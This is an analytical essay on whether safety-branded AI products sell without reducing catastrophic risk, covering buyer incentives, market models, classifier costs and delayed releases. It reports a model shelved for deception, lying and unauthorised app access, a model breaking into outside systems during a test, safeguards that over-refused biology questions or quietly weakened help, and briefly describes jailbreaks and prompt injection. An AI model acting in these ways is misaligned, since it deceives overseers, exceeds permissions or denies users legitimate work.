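# Whether safety-branded AI products can sell well without reducing catastrophic risk

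## What "safe" means when an AI product is sold

Some companies sell AI products by claiming that the products, or the companies themselves, are safer than the competition. A product is safety-branded if its seller markets it on its own safety, its maker's safety record, or a safety label or certificate. Most examples are assistants and agents that run on large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text). They answer questions, write code and increasingly carry out whole tasks alone.

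Several companies in this market also warn that AI could lead to disaster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, told prospective investors in October 2026 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass-casualty misuse of AI or the loss of human control over it. A company that sells more "safe" AI may be making such a catastrophe less likely, but higher sales don't prove that it is, because the safety that customers pay for can differ from the safety that prevents a catastrophe.

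### Forms of safety branding

In its broadest sense, "safe" describes a company's reputation. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, presents this legal form as consistent with the company's commitment to AI safety.

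Anthropic also uses this reputation to sell to businesses. Its *Safety and Security info sheet* for business customers describes the company's research on advanced models that might learn to hide their capabilities or intentions, and calls this a significant risk "in enterprise settings". A few lines later, it cites outside studies suggesting that Claude resists jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safety rules) better than other leading models. Concern about hidden intentions comes from research on losing control of AI, and the sheet presents it as a reason to choose a vendor.

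A company can also sell a safeguard as a feature. A safeguard is a technical measure that limits what a model will do or who may use it. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, limits or turns off functions that connect the assistant to the web or to outside services. It is meant to counter prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions, for instance in a web page, that trick the assistant into leaking information or misbehaving. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as a setting for users willing to trade some functionality for stricter guardrails. OpenAI offered it first on enterprise plans, in February 2026, and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

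Some AI products also carry safety labels or certificates. A safety label is a short statement or mark about a product's safety, issued by the seller, a tester or a government. OpenAI puts its own "Elevated Risk" labels on features that may expose users to higher security risks when ChatGPT connects to the web or to other companies' apps, according to SecurityBrief UK's *OpenAI unveils Lockdown Mode to counter prompt attacks* (2026). AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the start-up AIUC, leads to a certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, presents the AIUC-1 trustmark as a signal that an independent party has checked the agent, with quarterly red-teaming (staged attacks that look for weaknesses). arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software-quality site, lists six core principles behind the standard, including data privacy, security and safety, and cautions that one small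 company drives it.

AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, an example of safety sold separately from the product it protects. Its co-founder Rune Kvist is open about wanting more adoption, telling Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand to create confidence around AI adoption". Like a safety brand, the insurance makes nervous buyers willing to sign.

### Who bears the harm

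Product safety means protecting the buyer and the buyer's customers from ordinary harms such as wrong advice, data leaks and offensive output. The simplest way to distinguish it from protection against catastrophe is by who would be harmed.

Suppose a bank wants an assistant to answer customers' questions and help its programmers. Assistant A's maker has a reputation for caution. Assistant B is about as capable and costs less. A harm will affect which assistant the bank renews only if the bank notices it in time, through complaints, its accounts or a regulator's letter.

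| What goes wrong | Who bears the harm | Would the bank notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misstates the terms of a loan | The customer, then the bank through compensation | Yes |
| A prompt injection exposes account data | Customers and the bank | Yes, though perhaps late |
| An offensive reply circulates online | The bank's reputation | Yes, within a day |
| The assistant writes faulty code for the payment system | The bank and its customers | Yes |
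| A stranger uses the same model to make fake intimate images | The person in the images | No |
| Criminals use the same model to attack other companies | Those companies and their customers | Only if the bank is hit too |
| Someone uses the same model to help build a biological weapon | Potentially millions of people | Not before it happens |
| The maker loses control of a later model that the bank's fees helped to fund | Potentially everyone | Not before it happens |

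The top four rows are product safety and the bottom two are catastrophic risk. The fake images are neither, because they hurt outsiders badly, but one person at a time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses them as a typical case of harm that the developer doesn't bear. Many harms fall between the two categories in this way. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, draws on a register of 103 AI risks, including those to the Kenyan workers who label toxic content so that models can learn to avoid it. Chakravorti criticizes the prospectus for counting the harm AI could do to Anthropic's shareholders but not the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else.

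In the cyberattack row, the bank might be the victim, but this still gives it little reason to prefer A. The attacker chooses his own model, and he will use B if it helps more with attacks, whatever the bank has bought.

This division classifies harms rather than techniques. A filter that stops an assistant from insulting customers may use most of the same components as one that blocks instructions for making a pathogen, and Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against both accidental harm and misuse. A customer who pays for product safety therefore sometimes gets protection against catastrophe as well, depending on what the developer built the filter to catch.

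Developers' safety documents mostly treat catastrophic risks separately from the risks of ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, a document in which a developer says how it will manage risks as its models grow more capable. ("Frontier" models are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time.) OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Cohere's is a partial exception because it also covers insecure code and illegal discrimination in ordinary use, which are much more familiar concerns to a bank's compliance department than the risks in OpenAI's framework.

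### What a buyer will pay for, and what it can judge

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a sale. The price doesn't include it, so markets tend to underprice harm to outsiders. In the bank's table, every harm that falls only on strangers is an externality.

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give for a product or for one feature of it. For a business, one can work it out from the accounts. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models businesses that rent a language model from a provider, and writes each one's profit as

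profit = sales − production costs − safety-related costs − access fee − the firm's own spending on safety.

In Tsoy's example, a travel agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The safety-related costs are the damage to the agency's reputation and any penalties from regulators. For the bank, using invented figures, suppose B's mistakes would cost $500,000 a year and A's would cost $200,000. If the two products are otherwise alike, the bank should pay up to $300,000 a year more for A. A harm that isn't part of the bank's safety-related costs doesn't increase that amount, however large the harm is, unless the bank's directors care about it for its own sake. Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

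A catastrophe would presumably cost the bank money too. Businesses usually turn a rare, ruinous loss into a yearly cost by buying insurance, but that may not be possible here. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Even where the bank is willing to pay, it may not be able to tell what it is getting. A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, such as car repairs or medical treatment. Safety against rare events is a credence good, although much of an assistant's quality is not, because the bank's programmers will know within weeks whether the code runs. Suppose A leaks data once in ten years on average and B once in five. With A, the bank has about a 90% chance of getting through the first year without a leak, and with B about 80%, so it can learn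 almost nothing from a clean first year about which one it bought. The bank also cannot learn from using the model whether it would help a stranger make a weapon.

Sellers of credence goods have exploited buyers' inability to check quality before. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), a paper on how providers bill for language models, recalls the carmakers that falsified emissions data. That case is a close parallel to AI safety because clean exhaust mostly benefits people other than the driver. Buyers who expect abuse may stay away. In one simulation in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), language models played both the experts and the customers in a credence-goods market where customers could verify which treatment they had received. No customer ever approached an expert, although in theory verification should let honest experts win business through their prices. Simulated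 customers are an imperfect guide to corporate buyers, and real companies do buy AI in enormous quantities, probably because they buy it for the qualities they can judge and take the rest on trust.

### Measuring commercial success

Four measures show how attractive a product or its maker is commercially.

Sales are the most direct measure of commercial success. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. The number of customers is another measure. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from Ramp, a corporate-card company, showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026.

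A product can sell widely by being cheap, so a better measure of a safety brand is the premium that buyers pay over a comparable product without the brand. Retention, the share of customers who stay, shows whether they still think the premium is worthwhile after the first bill. Both looked vulnerable in the Axios report, where Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open-source models were as good.

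A company's valuation is the sum of what investors expect from all its future sales. At its offering price of $83 a share in November 2026, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (Inquisitr, 2026). The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

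None of these numbers isolates the effect of safety. A bank that picks A for its coding ability, without reading about its safety, still adds to the revenue, the customer count and the share price. Crediting the brand with a sale requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the measure, claim or sale in question. In this case, that means knowing whether the bank would have bought A without the safety branding. The same test applies to risk. If A refuses to help an attacker who then gets the same help from B, A's refusal does not prevent the attack.

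### From safety measure to risk

For sales to lower catastrophic risk, a chain of events has to hold from end to end:

safety measure → claim → purchase → response of the company and its rivals → risk

Suppose a bank is choosing between two AI products, A and B. The maker of A trains its model to refuse help with biological weapons and advertises this. The bank reads the advertisement and buys A. The maker of A now has more money, which it can put into better safeguards or into a more powerful model. The maker of B has lost a customer, and can respond by copying the refusals, cutting its price or rushing its next release. The net effect on risk depends on what both makers do.

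The refusals work from the day of release, whether or not any bank knows about them. The purchase can add a reason to keep them, money to improve them, and pressure on B to match them.

A safety-branded product can sell well without reducing catastrophic risk if its safety claim is false. Safetywashing means presenting a product, company or piece of research as safer, or more useful for safety, than it is, and it need not involve an outright lie. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of a company that advertises a method for improving a model's reasoning as a way to improve its adherence to human values. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes companies that report progress on safety tests whose scores rise along with general capability. Even if the scores are accurate, buyers mistake a gain in general capability for a gain in safety.

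A true safety claim can also concern harms other than catastrophic ones. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode may protect a bank's confidential files exactly as promised, but it would not hinder a would-be weapon-maker, who has no reason to switch it on. This break is probably the hardest to spot, since nobody has been misled and the customer is satisfied.

Even when a safety claim is true and relevant, growth or racing can cancel the gain. If a safeguard halves the chance that any given user causes a disaster, but the safety brand triples the number of users, the expected number of disasters rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). This assumes that the new users are as dangerous as the old ones and would not otherwise have used an AI product. In a race, each developer gains by reaching a capability before its rivals, and the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard,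 and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits this result to Armstrong and colleagues (2016). A safety-branded company that grows rich enough to compete at the frontier may give its rivals another reason to hurry.

Commercial success and lower risk can therefore come together, separately or not at all. For the bank's two assistants the four outcomes might look like this:

| | Lowers catastrophic risk | Does not lower catastrophic risk |
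|---|---|---|
| **Sells** | Banks choose A for its safeguards, the same safeguards stop weapon-makers, and B's maker copies them | Banks choose A because it leaks less data, and weapon-makers get the same help as before |
| **Does not sell** | A's maker blocks risky biology questions and loses laboratories as customers, but a weapon-maker goes without help | A's maker buys a safety badge that no bank asks for, for a safeguard that anyone can get around |

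"Sells" means the product sells better than it would have without the safety brand, and "lowers" means the product makes the risk lower than it would otherwise have been. The right-hand column includes products that make a catastrophe more likely and products that make no difference. Lockdown Mode would belong in the top right cell if businesses turned out to be choosing ChatGPT because of it.

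## Why businesses pay for safer AI

The simplest reason for a business to pay for safety is to have fewer accidents, which take up staff time and sometimes lead to lawsuits or fines. This is why the bank would pay up to $300,000 a year more for assistant A.

A larger saving can come from approval. Compliance staff decide which tools the bank's departments may use, and on what data. Suppose they let A but not B read loan files, and an assistant that can read them would save the lending department $2 million a year. A is then worth $2 million a year more to the bank than B, even before counting the cost of accidents. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, describes a real case from another regulated industry. The drug company Novo Nordisk built a system around Claude that compiles clinical trial reports in 10 to 15 minutes instead of 12 to 15 weeks. A drug company that couldn't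 clear a model for such documents would lose the whole saving, however capable the model was. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) similarly argues that contract terms on how long a vendor keeps a customer's data can matter more than benchmark scores.

If safety lowers the expected cost of each answer, the bank can also justify letting the assistant answer more questions. This benefits a seller who charges by use, but it offsets some of the safety gain, because more answers mean more chances for an accident.

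### How the market sets safety spending

Tsoy turns these savings into a game between one model provider and several businesses that rent its model and compete with one another. The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in making its model safer.
2. Each business bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each business decides how much to spend on further safety training of its own.
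4. The businesses choose how much to produce, and prices settle where customers buy all of it (economists call this Cournot competition).

Everyone looks ahead, so the game is solved backwards. The provider's investment depends on the fees it expects, and those fees depend on how much money a safer model will later make for the businesses.

Safety enters through the cost of producing one unit of a business's product:

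c = a + b/n^β

A business's unit cost is a + bn^(−β), where n is the amount of safety data behind the model it uses, a is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents that more training could prevent, and β measures how quickly training removes them. This form comes from scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors fall along a smooth curve as its training data grow. If a = 0.30, b = 0.10 and β = 0.5, values chosen for easy arithmetic, the unit cost is 0.40 with one unit of safety data, 0.35 with four and 0.325 with sixteen. Each halving of the preventable cost takes four times as much data, so a business that counts only its own losses will stop paying for more safety data well before the model is perfectly trained.

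Both the provider and the business can supply the data. The business's data count in full, but the provider's count for less because general safety training fits a particular business's problems less well.

Now suppose that two businesses rent the model, and ignore fees. Their products are partial substitutes, with substitutability 0.5 on a scale that runs from 0 (unrelated products) to 1 (identical ones). In equilibrium, the first business produces

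q₁ = (1.5 − 2c₁ + 0.5c₂) / 3.75

and its profit per unit of market size is q₁². With both costs at 0.40, output is 0.9/3.75 = 0.24 and profit is 0.0576. If the first business cuts its cost to 0.35, its output rises to 1/3.75, or about 0.267. Its rival's falls to 0.875/3.75, or about 0.233. The table gives the profits before either business pays for its safety data.

| Unit costs | First business's profit | Second business's profit | Combined profit |
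|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.0576 | 0.0576 | 0.1152 |
| 0.35 and 0.40 | 0.0711 | 0.0544 | 0.1256 |
| 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.0676 | 0.0676 | 0.1352 |

In the example, wider use offsets some of the safety gain. The first business produces 11% more than before, while its preventable accident cost per unit halves, so its total preventable accident cost falls by about 44% rather than 50%.

### Why competition raises safety spending

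Part of the first business's gain comes at the expense of its rival's profit, which pushes both to spend more than they would if they could coordinate. Suppose the extra safety data cost each business 0.012. Buying the data first raises a business's profit by 0.0135 before paying for it, so the first business buys it. The second can then raise its own profit from 0.0544 to 0.0676, again before paying for the data, so it buys the data too. Each ends up with 0.0676 − 0.012 = 0.0556, less than the 0.0576 it started with. Customers are better off, though, because the price falls from 0.64 to 0.61.

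Tsoy proves more generally that competing businesses spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit, but not necessarily more than is best for the industry and its customers together. At substitutability 0.5, spending exceeds that second level only if there are at least eight competitors. This calculation leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers.

The theorem compares what competing businesses choose with what a cartel would choose in the same market. It does not show that adding competitors increases safety. More competition shrinks profits, which reduces what each business gains from a lower unit cost. At substitutability 0.5, going from two competitors to ten cuts that gain by more than half, so each business buys less safety data of its own.

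### What the provider gains

In the basic model, the provider pays nothing when an accident happens, so it earns money from safety only through its fees. The provider and its customer split the gain from their deal according to their bargaining power. If the provider's share is 40% and it charges a flat subscription, A's $300,000 safety advantage raises the bank's yearly fee by $120,000, and the bank keeps the other $180,000. Charging per token (the small chunks of text providers use to measure usage) brings in somewhat less, because it makes each use more expensive and the bank uses the product less. The provider therefore invests more in safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges per token.

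A provider also has an advantage over any single customer because one round of safety training serves them all. With enough customers, it may invest so much that they stop doing safety work themselves. Until then, its work only replaces theirs. Each business has a target level of safety and adds only what it needs to reach it, so when the provider does more, the business does less and the accident rate stays the same. In Tsoy's main theorem, total safety is the larger of what the businesses would reach on their own and what the provider would supply if they did nothing. A bank that chooses a safer model may therefore save money on its own safety work without becoming any safer.

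The provider may still invest too little, because it bears the full cost of the training but collects only part of the benefit. If its share is 40% and the effect of its data grows with the square root of the amount, it buys about 16% of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as its customers are still adding to what it provides. The customers would be willing to pay for more as a group, but nobody makes that offer because each of them bargains alone, after the provider has already invested. Competition among the customers has the opposite effect because it makes safety worth more to each of them, so the model doesn't predict underinvestment in every market.

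In this model, adding rival providers lowers fees but doesn't change safety investment. A business that instead runs an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download, generally ends up with less safety in total because no provider spreads the cost over many customers.

The model also leaves out providers that compete with their own customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) shows how such a provider can profit by giving rival applications slower service, fewer features or no access to its best model. The incentive grows with the profit margin on the provider's own application and weakens if rivals can easily leave. Besanson considers the risk elevated for coding agents, where Anthropic's Claude Code competes with products built on Claude. If providers also withheld better safeguards, a business willing to pay for a safer model might be unable to buy one.

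### Why the model stops short of catastrophes

Tsoy's mathematics depends on excluding catastrophic risks. The cost formula assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as data accumulate, and the theorems use an approximation that holds only if the cost of preventable accidents is small compared with the businesses' margins. Catastrophes have no such track record, and their cost would not be small. The proof that competition encourages safety spending therefore covers only small, recurring accidents, such as a chatbot misstating the terms of a booking.

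Some of the training the model covers teaches an assistant to refuse to help with misconduct, but these refusals count in the model only to the extent that the misconduct would have cost the business money.

### What minimum standards do

A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the finished product. If the businesses already exceed it, nothing changes. Otherwise, they rise to meet it, and the provider invests at least as much as before. The regulator can instead audit the provider's model. In Tsoy's analysis, auditing never lowers total safety but often doesn't raise it either, because the businesses respond to a safer model by doing less. Total safety rises only if the provider has to do more than the businesses would have achieved alone. Very strict rules of either kind cut profits, and may lead businesses to give up the model or the provider to leave the market. These results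 assume perfect enforcement.

Liability also does not always improve safety. If the law moves part of the existing cost of accidents from businesses to the provider, the provider raises its fees to recover it, and safety stays the same. Adding to the total liability makes preventing accidents more valuable, but it also makes everyone poorer through accidents that no training can prevent. If those are a large share of all accidents, investment in safety may fall.

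*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak standard can make products less safe. In the paper's game, a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it to a particular use, such as medical screening. The two first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then brings the model up to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. Revenue is proportional to the final level, and each side's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

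If the constants are 1 and the developer and specialist split revenue equally, then without regulation the developer raises safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it further to 0.50, and each earns 0.1875. Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, just below the unregulated level. The developer can then stop safety work altogether, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. Safety drops to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to about 0.005. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every revenue split that gives both sides a share, some weak rule of this kind lowers safety.

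Regulating both sides can fix this. With a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each side earns 0.25, more than without any rules. A non-binding agreement would not achieve this, because once the developer had met its minimum, the specialist would earn more by stopping below 1.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference partly to the other model's squared costs. The reason seems to be that in Tsoy's model, each unit of safety data costs a business the same however much it buys, so the business fills any gap the developer leaves, up to its own target, with or without a rule. A weak rule then gives the developer nothing new to exploit. In the other model, each step costs the specialist more than the last, and a specialist working alone on an unsafe AI would raise its safety only to 0.25. Which model fits better depends on the harm.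 A bank can probably correct wrong answers about loans with its own filters and training data, but it could hardly make up for work the developer had skipped on whether the AI hides its intentions.

### What buyers say they want

Both models assume that safety brings in money. Surveys of business buyers give some evidence for this, although investors in AI vendors ran several of the best-known surveys.

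The figure most favorable to safety comes from a November 2024 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which Willison (2024) quotes. Organizations that had moved to a new language model most often cited "security and safety considerations" as a reason (46%), just ahead of price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, but the survey's wording is a bigger problem. Someone worried about leaked client files would give the same answer as someone worried about engineered pathogens, and the first worry is surely much more common in purchasing departments.

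Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and start-ups between June 30 and July 10, 2025, and summarized the result as "Enterprises Switch Models for Performance, Not Price". In the previous year, 11% had changed vendors, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing vendor. The firm credited Anthropic's rise to its strength in coding, advances in training, and models that use tools. It did not list safety, although it invests in Anthropic and so had an incentive to.

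The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in OpenAI, got a similar answer from 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). Executives who used Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis consistently pointed to rapid gains in capability. The sample was not random and may lean toward firms that are ahead with AI.

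The two firms disagree about which company leads, and each puts the one it invests in first. Menlo Ventures gave Anthropic 32% of business usage and OpenAI 25%, whereas Wang and colleagues found 78% of companies using OpenAI's models in production and 44% using Anthropic's. They measured different things half a year apart, so they may both be right. The firms have opposing financial interests, so their agreement that capability drives the choice is fairly good evidence. Market shares alone are weak evidence of why businesses choose a product. For example, in a VentureBeat survey from August 2026, 33% of the 162 enterprises that named a main platform for AI agents chose OpenAI and 11% chose Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). That difference could reflect safety, price or habit.

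Trust matters to these buyers, but mostly in the sense of security, reliability and compliance. In the a16z survey, 65% of companies preferred established suppliers when they had the option, citing trust, fit with existing systems and simpler procurement. Wang and colleagues were surprised that data security was also among the reasons for preferring closed models to open ones. Over half of the companies said that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had sped up their adoption of AI, in part because accuracy and explanations gave them more confidence.

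Control over data seems to have become more important to businesses during 2026. Forlini (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing over "zero data retention", under which the vendor keeps no copy of what a customer sends, while more businesses turn to open models to get guaranteed control. EY (2026), a professional services firm, reported in December that senior US leaders accept higher overhead and slower rollouts to secure their data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single vendor. These leaders are willing to spend money and accept delays for safety. For most companies, though, "governing autonomous systems" probably means keeping their own agents from deleting files or sending the wrong email, rather than preventing a loss of control over AI.

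Keeping customers' prompts private can even weaken protection against misuse. Anthropic has a team that investigates users whose prompts look suspicious, and according to Kahn it caught Chinese hackers using Claude to break into critical infrastructure in Vietnam. A vendor that keeps no prompts would presumably have less to investigate. The bank's wish for privacy is reasonable, but the same contract would also appeal to someone making a weapon.

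Vendors also sell reliability as safety. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, and described the test as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" A model that passes this test can still help someone who wants to cause harm.

The interests of buyers and outsiders are most alike on resistance to jailbreaks. Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce said that its customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. According to Kahn, a successful jailbreak might produce instructions for a bioweapon, company secrets or hate speech. A bank has its own reasons to fear leaked secrets and hate speech, and the same defense may also block bioweapon instructions.

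## What safety measures cost in lost sales

Safeguards can lose sales by blocking harmless requests, making the service slower or more expensive, delaying a release, or keeping some customers away. For example, a filter that keeps hate speech and weapon instructions out of a bank's assistant will sometimes block the bank's legitimate questions.

| Cost | Who notices | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
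| Harmless requests refused | Users whose work resembles a forbidden topic, such as biologists | Share of harmless requests, or of sessions, that a filter blocks |
| Slower or dearer service | Businesses that pay by the token, and the developer | Extra computing per request, response times, prices |
| Later release | The developer and its investors, and customers who were expecting the product | Weeks between a finished model and its sale |
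| Restricted access | Would-be customers who don't qualify | Rejected or abandoned applications |

Developers can see the first two costs in their own logs. Sales lost to restricted access are the easiest to underestimate, because a laboratory that never applies leaves no record.

### Wrong refusals and computing costs

Anthropic has published both figures for successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, smaller AI models that screen what users ask Claude and what Claude answers. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a list of rules. Under these rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons.

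Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype of the classifiers had high refusal rates and high computing costs. The updated version still refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and added 23.7% to computing costs, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on its successor, says these costs limited where the company could use the updated version.

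The successor costs far less to run because it uses a larger classifier only on suspicious exchanges. A probe, a simple calculation on signals already passing through Claude as it writes, first screens every exchange at almost no cost. If the larger classifier adds 40% to the cost of each exchange it checks, and the probe passes on 2% of exchanges, the average cost rises by only 0.8%. The probe can also be more sensitive, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

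In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. An employee who sends 50 harmless requests a day would be wrongly refused about once a week at the 2025 rate and about once every two months at the 0.05% rate. Anthropic says the system also increases computing by about 1%, measured on Claude Opus 4.0 rather than Sonnet 4.5.

Customers will hardly notice a safeguard that adds 1% to costs. In November 2026, Anthropic cut the price of its top model by 20%, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It charges twice that for a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast, presumably because some customers will pay for speed. A safeguard that noticeably slowed the service would therefore also lose money.

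The 2025 overhead would hurt sales most when computing capacity is scarce. Hardware that could serve 100 customers without the filter would serve about 81 with it, and 99 with the newer version. In September 2026, OpenAI was so short of capacity that it paused new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Heavy use of its Astra model caused the shortage, not safeguards, but a company that short of capacity would have to turn away more customers to use more of it for safety.

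### Who gets refused

Wrong refusals can be rare on average and still make a product useless to a whole profession. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent questions on some topics to a weaker Claude model instead of refusing them. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.38% rate, which is a share of requests rather than sessions. If a session has 20 requests and wrong refusals fall at random, a 0.38% rate affects about 7% of sessions.

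Fable 5's refusals and fallbacks were concentrated in science and cybersecurity. The testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. A bank's loan officers could probably have used Fable 5 for weeks without a fallback, but a microbiologist could hardly have used it for work at all. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes how some users' sessions stopped midway through a task and how the blocking became a running joke. One observer wrote that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

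Anthropic had made the biology filter this broad because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model for everybody by "weeks or months", according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August, the company rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, had about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code. In early tests of Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

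If these cuts compound, about 9 biology fallbacks and 16 cybersecurity fallbacks remain for every 100 at launch. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the cuts on different sets of products. Part of September's drop came from a policy change rather than fewer mistakes, because Anthropic began to let Fable users look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1.

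A safeguard can also provoke a backlash even if it affects almost nobody. For some requests about AI research, Fable 5's launch safeguards weakened the model's help without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, but Fortune (2026) describes a backlash from critics who thought a tool should either do the job or refuse openly. Their objection also made commercial sense, because customers can work around a fallback they can see, while a hidden one gives them a reason to doubt every disappointing answer.

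### Late and cancelled releases

Delaying a model's release costs its maker revenue, even though customers rarely miss a model they have never used. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model added 5% to sales (an invented figure), each week of delay would cost about $65 million.

This helps explain why Anthropic chose to release a model with a crude filter rather than delay the release for a long time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic publicly released one of its Mythos-class models, its most powerful, less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were good enough to do so.

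On September 28, 2026, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Businesses buying agents want this ability most.

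The lost sales were probably smaller than the headlines suggest. GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier in September and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers always had a recent model to buy. GPT-6.1 Astra might also have sold badly, because at least some of what made it unsafe also made it a worse product. A bank, for example, doesn't want an agent that deceives its staff and opens applications without permission.

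OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models has a competitive cost.

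Weak safeguards can also take a product off the market. Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 had been on sale for only weeks when the US government imposed export controls because their safeguards could be bypassed. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models returned on July 1 with a new classifier. A fair estimate of the sales lost to a filter should subtract the sales it saves by preventing such withdrawals.

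### One model in two versions

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to anyone, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. It offers Mythos, with looser safeguards in those fields, to organizations vetted through two verification programs. Both have the same list price.

Suppose 1,000 organizations want to buy an AI model. 950 never ask about dangerous topics, 45 are honest laboratories and security firms, and 5 are planning an attack. A developer that sells only an unfiltered model makes 1,000 sales and helps five attackers. If it adds a strict filter, it stops the attackers from getting much help but loses the 45 laboratories and security firms as customers. If it holds the model back until it has a perfect filter, it sells nothing in the meantime. With two versions, it can sell the filtered model to the general public and a less restricted one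 to as many of the 45 as it can check.

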